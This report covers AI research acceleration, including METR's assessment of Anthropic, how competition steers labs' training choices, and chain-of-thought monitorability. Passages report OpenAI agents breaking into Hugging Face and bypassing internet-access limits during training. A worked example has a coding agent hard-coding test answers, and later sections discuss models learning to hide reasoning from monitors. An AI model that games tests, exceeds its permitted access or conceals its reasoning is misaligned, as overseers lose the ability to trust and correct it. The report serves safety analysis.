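A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so private copies for 100,000 customers would need 100 petabytes. They would also be slow to run, because the provider could no longer load one set of weights and use it to answer many customers at once. Adapters with a thousandth as many parameters would cut the storage to 100 terabytes and let customers share the main model. But a small set of changeable weights may not hold enough information. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of a model's 24 layers, it didn't benefit from longer texts as a model with full attention did, but it did when they updated six.

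Privacy is easier to protect when a model stores what it learns in notes rather than in its weights. A company can find and delete a note about a client, but information in the weights has no single location. The surest way to remove it is to restore an older copy of the model and repeat all later training without the client's data. Training one model on several customers' data also risks revealing one customer's secrets to another. Giving each company its own weights prevents this, but the model could still reveal payroll information to other staff within the company.

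Testing also becomes harder, because a developer can no longer check one model and run it unchanged for everyone. FrontierMath Erdős costs about $20,000 a run, so testing each of 10,000 customers' versions once would cost $200 million. Cheaper tests can miss slow forgetting. For a score near 50%, a 1,000-question test has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it wouldn't detect a drop of 0.1 points from one night to the next, even though the loss would reach 36 points in a year. Developers would need to compare each version with the original model as well as the previous night's version, and keep older weights to restore when a test fails.

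## AI systems that do AI research

Most of the methods described so far came from people who tried ideas on small models and scaled up the ones that worked. AI systems can now do parts of that work. They may find the next improvement to pretraining, reinforcement learning or looping sooner than people would alone, and the improved model can then help with later research. This process is often called recursive self-improvement, though some researchers reserve the term for a system that develops its successor without human help.

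### The research cycle

A researcher who wants to know whether a looped model learns more if it makes extra passes late in training must first decide whether the question is worth the compute. She then designs a fair comparison, writes the code, runs the experiment, interprets the results and decides whether to run a larger test.

Coding has changed the most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, code that neither people nor models understand well is now more common. Much AI research can tolerate this, because most experiments are fairly small and self-contained.

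Models also do well at running and improving experiments when a program can score the result. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with new models. They report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

There is less evidence on how well AI systems choose what to try. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Interpreting results seems harder. hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card describes an unpublished machine learning task on which the model tested hypotheses and fixed failures competently but missed the final insight. The model had little time and might have done better with more, but the task was also unusually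 easy to verify.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who drew lessons from four attempts to automate the whole research cycle and found weaknesses in both taste (the choice of ideas) and execution.

### When coding gets ten times faster

If coding takes a share s of the cycle and becomes k times faster, the whole cycle becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Take a ten-week project with four weeks of coding. Coding ten times faster cuts those four weeks to 0.4, so the project takes 6.4 weeks and the cycle is about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would leave six weeks of other work, for a speed-up of 1.7. To double the overall speed, the other six weeks would also have to shrink to 4.6.

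The calculation assumes that people keep doing research in the same way. If code takes almost no time to write, a researcher might run ten crude experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to estimate how much this matters. If every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, and coding took 40% of the time, total code could rise to at most 1.7 times its previous level. An eightfold rise therefore means that coding took far more than 40% of the time, that researchers now use more code per project, or that each line is worth less.

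If the lines of code are as good and as concise as before, as Kwa assumes, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about quality is the weakest part of the argument, because AI models can produce a lot of code that a person would have written more briefly or not at all.

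A controlled trial would be better evidence but has become hard to run. METR (2026) found that many developers no longer wanted to take part in its trial because they would have to do some tasks without AI. The developers who benefit most may be the most likely to refuse, which would cause the trial to underestimate the benefit. Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew people had overestimated the benefit in earlier studies.

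### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out when faster research would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

a × b × c > 1.

Here the factor a is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The factor b is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The factor c is the number of points gained when algorithms improve enough to reach the same capability with 1/e (about 37%) of the training compute.

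They estimate a at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. The product of a, b and c then exceeds 1 if b is above about 15%. They estimate b from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so each point added about 9% to productivity.

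The product is therefore about 0.59, so each round of feedback adds less than the one before. If a discovery makes algorithms 10% more efficient, the resulting model speeds up research enough to add just under 6%. The next round adds about 3%, and the total gain levels off at about 26%. If b were 20%, the product would be 1.3 and the rounds would grow, from 10% to 13% to 17%.

The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on uncertain numbers. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise a to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate for b. But they think the survey's fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, the figure would mean the company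 would be equally happy with no AI and technical staff who did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. It calls that very unlikely. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower a. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

An acceleration that passes the threshold can still end. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but another tenfold reduction saves only 4.5% of the original cost. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

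Shortages of compute and data can also limit progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some methods help only in larger training runs, so many good ideas may go untested until machines are free. The feedback might also improve only narrow abilities. Models could become much better at optimising code and benchmark scores, and so speed up AI research, without improving as much at tasks whose results are hard to check.

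### METR's study of Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge the speed of AI research mainly from released models and the companies' own statements. METR had much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people, and studied data on unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

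The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, for about 300 models. To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

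According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress is now 2 times as fast as before and would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

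Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. The bottleneck calculation shows how much the two gains can differ.

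### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

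In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The two organisations therefore disagree less about the evidence than the labels "doubled" and "not doubled" suggest. The label matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed.

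Anthropic also reported in September that, by its estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude could lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, but the results on judgement and interpretation give reason to doubt that.

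OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its safety framework defined High as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, required either a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress. A High rating is therefore consistent with METR's picture of Anthropic, but it is a judgement of the model's usefulness and doesn't establish that OpenAI's progress has doubled. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete also measure the model's abilities, not how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

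### Objections to the estimate

Spending on compute was growing throughout this period, and Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that larger training runs might be a simpler explanation for the jump to Mythos Preview. He thought AI assistance was probably not enough to explain it. But steady growth in compute should produce steady progress, so compute could explain a change in pace only if its growth had changed. METR replies that it is confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. McCandlish's figures for training compute, which were well below the earlier trend, fit this view.

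However, METR's finding doesn't completely separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute. Agents run on compute, so a company that uses more AI in research also spends more on compute. Experiments use compute too, and faster growth in experimental compute could speed up progress even if final training runs grew no faster than before.

Another possible cause is reasoning training, which Epoch AI links to an earlier acceleration. But METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes the arrival of reasoning models. Reasoning training could explain the later acceleration only if it had started improving even faster. That may have happened, possibly in part because AI helped build training tasks.

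The estimate also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If the older scores were too low, part of the doubling is a measurement error. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

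The index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could rise quickly while progress on research judgement stays slow. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated models' growing effects in the real world.

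Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

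The redactions matter most for predictions. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed much of the analysis behind that finding. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information and that it isn't confident in its current view. The evidence that Anthropic's benchmark progress has sped up is fairly strong, but the 80% share for AI is an informed guess, and the forecast of no serious bottlenecks has even weaker support.

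### New methods or faster engineering

No published result shows an AI system inventing a method as important as the transformer or the reinforcement learning behind o1. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The best-documented achievements are in engineering and tuning, such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's computers. The redacted text could include a more original discovery, but the interviews suggest that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers.

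Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern because some research is much easier to check than other research. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster. A new model design may look good at small scale and fail in a large run, as many variations on looping might, so testing it requires large runs that are slow and expensive. In mathematics, models can produce original arguments when a proof checker can reject the bad ones, but AI research has no equivalent way to check whether a design will still work with a thousand times the compute.

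Faster engineering can lead to a new method sooner, even if people still think of every idea. If one idea in 200 leads to an important advance, a team that tests 50 a year waits four years on average, and a team that tests 100 a year waits two. The gain is smaller if the extra ideas are worse than the ones the team would have tested anyway, or if all the promising ones need a large training run.

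## How competition directs money and compute among the routes

A team that can test more ideas still has to choose which ones get a large training run. Companies rarely publish how they make that choice. OpenAI's Pachocki has publicly described some of his company's motives, and so have researchers who left large companies to pursue other methods. Other motives can only be inferred from what companies buy, sell and copy.

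### Building on what already works

If a reinforcement learning project and a new architecture were equally likely to succeed, the reinforcement learning project would still bring in money sooner and put less at risk. It can start from a model the company already sells and run on processors the company already has. It can also cost much less than pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If the run fails, the company still has the original model. A new architecture usually needs pretraining from scratch and new software to run fast, and small tests may not show whether it works at full size.

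OpenAI gives a similar reason, though it concerns scale more than payback. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company concentrated on "a small number of very scalable directions" after seeing steady returns from compute around 2017, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He regards most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way, because progress on algorithms tends to follow access to compute.

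Hardware narrows the choice further. Rohan Anil, a former pretraining lead for Google's Gemini, argues that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real machines, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Today's processors and software suit transformers well, partly because engineers have spent years tuning them for that design. A better architecture can therefore lose its first comparison with transformers because nobody has tuned the hardware and software for it.

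### Training for paying customers

Scale AI sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training agents. In February 2026, its product head, Chetan Rane, said reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale's training work, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Rane was describing demand for his own product, and one supplier's orders don't show how its customers divide their compute. The article took the shift as a sign that traditional training had reached some limits, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster at about that time, starting with GPT-5.3 by Mowshowitz's reading. Although Scale AI's figure is good evidence of what companies were buying, it is a poor guide to which method could still improve the most.

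Each training environment covers a particular job. To teach an agent to use banking websites, for example, the trainers have to build almost every page and step it might encounter. Rane says AI companies are diverging in the jobs they choose: some pursue programming, others business customers and others consumers. He also says training on one set of tasks generalises only partly to others. If so, abilities that nobody pays for may improve slowly while the main benchmarks rise.

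AI companies emphasize programming partly because customers want it, but also because code is easy to check and better coding agents speed up the companies' own research. OpenAI has acknowledged the last motive. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but prioritizes automating AI research because it sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier.

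### What a completed task costs

Customers want finished work, so the price of a token matters less than the number of tokens and attempts a task takes. Suppose a company can use a large model that writes briefly or a small one that writes at length:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use | 200 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Operations per attempt | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
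| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Cost per attempt | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Cost per completed task | 6.3 cents | 10 cents |

The operations are twice the parameters times the tokens. This leaves out attention, which would add more operations for the longer text. The last row divides the operations per attempt by the success rate, assuming that attempts are independent and that a program can recognise success with no extra compute. The small model uses a tenth as many operations per token but 60% more per completed task. It would use less compute per completed task than the large model if it needed fewer than 37,500 tokens per attempt.

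If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $2, a completed task costs about $2.56 with the large model and $3.43 with the small one. Computing is now a small part of the cost, which depends almost entirely on the success rate. Competition for customers who need human checking therefore rewards reliability. When a program does the checking, competition also rewards short answers and small models.

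A developer can also spend more on training to reduce the cost of running a model. If an extra $50 million of training cut the large model's answers from 5,000 tokens to 4,000, it would save 1 cent per attempt and pay for itself after 5 billion attempts. A company with many users can recover that money quickly, but a small laboratory may never recover it. The same saving gives developers a reason to move reasoning out of written text, which could make models harder to monitor.

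Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how serious the cost of inference is. Ord argues that much of the gain from reasoning models comes from letting them write more, which someone has to pay for on every use, unlike a one-off training cost. Epoch AI expects the burden to fade sooner, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Both can be right. If each new capability at first costs ten times as much to use as the last one did, but its cost then falls tenfold a year, the frontier stays expensive while each capability soon becomes cheap. Ord's concern then matters most to people who need the newest capability at once, and less to those who can wait for its cost to fall.

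### Copying and secrecy

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to keep the reasoning free of pressure to look good, and a secondary reason was to prevent competitors from distilling the model. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 along with its weights and a description of the method. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores about 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below the full o1.

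Hiding the text therefore did not protect OpenAI's lead for long. But DeepSeek had introduced GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, before o1-preview came out, so R1 was not simply a copy. OpenAI's release showed that the approach worked at scale, which may have been as useful to competitors as any technical detail.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. This lag is in overall ability, and competitors may copy a particular method faster or slower, but it gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. Suppose a new architecture costs $100 million to test, has a 10% chance of working, and would earn its developer an extra $100 million a month until others matched it. With a four-month lead, the expected return is 0.1 × $400 million, or $40 million, which is less than the test costs. The lead would have to last more than 10 months for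 the test to be worthwhile, and at 12 months the expected return is $120 million.

Short leads therefore discourage expensive experiments, even ones that would benefit the whole industry. They also make secrecy more valuable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading companies usually treat pretraining measurements as trade secrets. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, it acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Competition also led Anthropic to redact METR's study, on the grounds that the details would help other developers go faster.

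Secrecy hinders research. Several companies may pay for the same failed experiment because none of them reports it, and outsiders can't tell whether looping, search or better data produced a gain.

### Money for the less favoured routes

Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI is the most direct evidence that a large company can turn down a new approach. Tworek led the work on o1 and o3 and left in January 2026. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that he said he could no longer do the fundamental research he wanted to do there. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) cites a Wired report that he had struggled to get resources and disagreed with Pachocki about the direction of research. These accounts mainly give Tworek's side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to use the compute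 elsewhere.

Tworek once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought human-level AI might arrive the following year. According to 机器之心, he told an interviewer that test scores then rose, but models were not as reliable in real use. Researchers base training tasks and tests on the same idea of what a model should be able to do, so progress on one produces progress on the other. Core Automation, the company he founded with Anil, wants to make learning after deployment part of the model's architecture. In January it was seeking $500 million to $1 billion, which it is not known to have raised.

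LeCun's AMI Labs has $1.03 billion for world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Silver wants to build "superlearners", agents that gain new abilities by trial and error in simulations instead of learning from human text, which he compares to a fossil fuel. The company has since hired senior people from Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

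Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has more money but has disclosed less about its methods. He says it studies "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". In July 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in Safe Superintelligence, which has no product but expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* puts its earlier fundraising at about $2 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave a total of $7 billion. Nvidia's investment might explain some of the difference, but neither company has confirmed that. The Globes headline also suggests that Safe Superintelligence may be building a language model, so its route could be less unusual than its reputation implies.

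Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July to build agents that keep learning from their surroundings. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that they eventually want to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton wants it to have a trillion parameters, and calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. Oak Lab did not announce a funding figure at launch.

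These sums are large for research but small next to the leading companies' budgets. The total is about $10 billion, counting the highest figure for Safe Superintelligence and everything Core Automation hoped to raise. OpenAI alone raised $110 billion from Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank in February 2026, a deal Kantrowitz mentions.

The same suppliers also back competing methods. Nvidia and Google invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which uses Nvidia's chips through Google's cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD invested in Odyssey, which builds world models, in a round that The Irish Times put at €267 million (*Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). A chip or cloud company can profit whichever method succeeds, as long as it runs on the company's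 machines. It has less reason to support a method that needs far less computing, such as Sutton's 20-watt agent, though nobody has documented investors rejecting a project for this reason.

A specialised laboratory may also lose its independence. In September 2026 AMD agreed to buy World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's world-model company, for about $8.2 billion in shares. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* quotes Li as saying that her company needed to get "closer to the hardware". The World Labs team will continue its research and could get better access to chips, but AMD also expects the work to help shape its own future processors.

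Large companies fund unusual research, as start-ups do. Google and Meta produced much of the published work on world models, and Google developed several of the designs for learning after deployment. But publishing a small experiment costs much less than training a frontier model with the same method, and a large company may stop after the experiment.

These efforts do more to offset imitation in developing ideas than in testing them at large scale. If a method shows a clear advantage at modest cost, only one laboratory needs to try it, because the largest companies can then copy it. Ten billion dollars is plenty to fund that kind of trial. A method that looks worse until someone spends billions on it or builds different chips still has few potential backers.

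### The case for competition

Competition has also made existing methods better and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's low cost per task and the frequent changes of leader on Epoch AI's index are signs of this. A company without rivals would have had less reason to lower its prices or release improvements as quickly.

Copying discourages some expensive experiments, but it also spreads the benefits of successful ones. By publishing R1, DeepSeek gave other researchers a working recipe and a model to study. Many of the controlled experiments on reinforcement learning, search and looping use open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, and could not have used closed ones in the same way. Competition between chip suppliers also helped Safe Superintelligence, an unconventional laboratory, gain a large increase in compute. The laboratory had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder describes Nvidia's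 investment in it partly as a way to fend off Google.

This is strong evidence that competition improves and spreads methods that already work. It is weaker evidence that competition helps methods that need years of investment before they work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the first convincing results from reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before o1-preview. A competitive company can therefore support a project without immediate sales. But that project built on pretrained language models, which OpenAI already had.

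### Pauses and shared limits

Safety incidents have sometimes led labs to pause training despite the pressure to move fast. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until late August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments.

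In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped the affected run and announced a wider pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. But by November, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and was reporting its lowest pretraining loss so far.

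At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind. After four months it would be nearly 5 points behind, losing roughly its whole lead over the best open models. One company can therefore pause briefly without losing much ground, but a long pause is much easier if others stop too.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Days earlier, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that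 voluntary slowdowns would become common, but he also gave an argument for continuing quickly, that defending against dangerous AI may require much smarter models.

In November he proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Hindustan Times questions whether competitors would accept this, particularly developers of open models and Anthropic, which now has public shareholders.

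Any such limit would affect which methods companies choose as well as how fast they progress. A cap on loss alone would restrict improvements in pretraining but leave companies free to spend more on reinforcement learning, search and harnesses, which can raise capability without lowering the loss. OpenAI allows for this by suggesting that the limits also use other measurements. The August pauses had the opposite effect because they applied to reinforcement learning and left pretraining largely unrestricted.

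## Competition and readable reasoning

Competition also affects whether people can still follow how models reason. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki says OpenAI's tests show that the company can rely on this method less and less. Several routes to better reasoning contribute to the decline. A developer that takes one of them gets a better or cheaper model, while other companies and the public share the added risk.

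### What an overseer can learn from the text

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It notices that the test checks only three inputs, so it writes a program that returns the expected answers for those three and nothing useful for any others. The code might look like an ordinary list of special cases. But if the chain of thought includes "the test only checks three values, so I can return those", a monitor can see what the agent is doing.

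*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is so informative. A transformer has to write out the steps of a difficult task because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Models also struggle to keep information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

Neither reason guarantees a complete record. A model can do an easy task entirely inside its layers, so a harmful action that takes little thought may leave no trace in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls monitoring this text promising but imperfect, because it misses some misbehaviour. The paper also warns that readable reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

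*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues that for most purposes a chain of thought doesn't have to describe the model's computation faithfully, as long as it lets an overseer identify particular things about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. For example, it might omit how the model multiplied two numbers and still reveal a plan to cheat.

In April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released many of OpenAI's tests and the code for its main measure, g-mean². This is the square of a geometric mean, which comes to

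share of bad runs flagged × share of good runs passed.

A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.855. One that flags every run scores 0, because it passes none of the good ones.

### Two developers and a cheaper method

Suppose developers A and B can each switch to a method that makes reasoning cheaper but less readable. Switching is worth $3 billion a year to the developer that does it. Each switch also makes a serious accident more likely, at an expected cost of $2 billion a year to each developer, because an accident at one company would damage trust in both. The table shows the yearly result in billions of dollars, compared with neither switching:

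| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| A switches | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B keeps its reasoning readable, A earns $1 billion a year by switching and nothing by staying readable. If B switches, A loses $1 billion a year by switching and $2 billion by staying readable. A therefore does better by switching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both switch and lose $1 billion a year, although both would have preferred that neither had switched. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

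Suppose a developer gains g by switching, and each switch does harm h to every developer, including the one that switches. With two developers, each does better by switching, whatever the other does, when g > h, but both end up worse off if they both switch when g < 2h. With n developers, the second condition becomes g < nh, so more competitors widen the range of h in which each prefers to switch and all end up worse off. With five developers and a gain of $3 billion, that range runs from $0.6 billion to $3 billion.

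The most doubtful assumption is that a developer's own share of the harm is smaller than its gain. OpenAI uses chains of thought to study how its models behave outside their training tasks, and Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If a company can't safely use a model that it can't monitor, h might be $4 billion, and neither developer would switch. But lower computing costs appear in next month's accounts, while the harm is uncertain and may come years later, so a company under pressure could easily underestimate h.

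The table also assumes that each developer decides once and can't respond to the other. Disclosure alone wouldn't change the payoffs, because A would still gain from switching after learning that B had switched. Disclosure helps if the developers expect to compete for years and each will stay readable only as long as the other does. A secret switch then earns A $1 billion a year until B finds out and switches too, after which A loses $1 billion a year. Over two years, a switch that B discovers after six months earns A $0.5 billion and then loses it $1.5 billion. Switching is profitable only if it stays hidden for more than half the period.

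With verification, the developers could also sign an agreement with penalties. If an audit had a 50% chance of catching a secret switch, a penalty above $2 billion would remove the $1 billion incentive to switch. The agreement would not bind a third developer that hadn't signed it.

### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought (CoT), and CoT controllability is how well it can control what it writes in one. These proxies correspond closely to Korbak's two reasons for optimism. An overseer learns less from a model's written steps if the model doesn't need them or can choose what they reveal.

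Lower perplexity in the pretrained model and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The pretraining finding is the most troubling for the two developers in the table. A developer can give up one unusual architecture and look for gains elsewhere, but every developer wants a model that predicts text better. In this case the gain from "switching" is a large part of AI progress itself, so a developer that stays readable may have to accept a weaker model. This helps explain why Pachocki wants a shared limit based partly on pretraining loss.

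In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. The correlation is strong, but newer models also differ in architecture and later training, so comparing models can't show that pretraining causes the whole effect.

Pachocki's September essay suggests how reinforcement learning might increase controllability. Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Training a model to word its messages acceptably may also change how it words its private reasoning.

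In March 2026, however, OpenAI found that models had little control over their chains of thought and that further training after pretraining reduced it. Together with the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control, this suggests that the type of training matters and that a developer may be able to avoid some of the damage.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. They measure a model's opportunity to hide its reasoning, which the model may not use. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the researchers stress that control over the chain of thought doesn't prove a model intends to deceive, and that in some tests the models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. The study is therefore better evidence that a safeguard is weakening than of how often it fails today.

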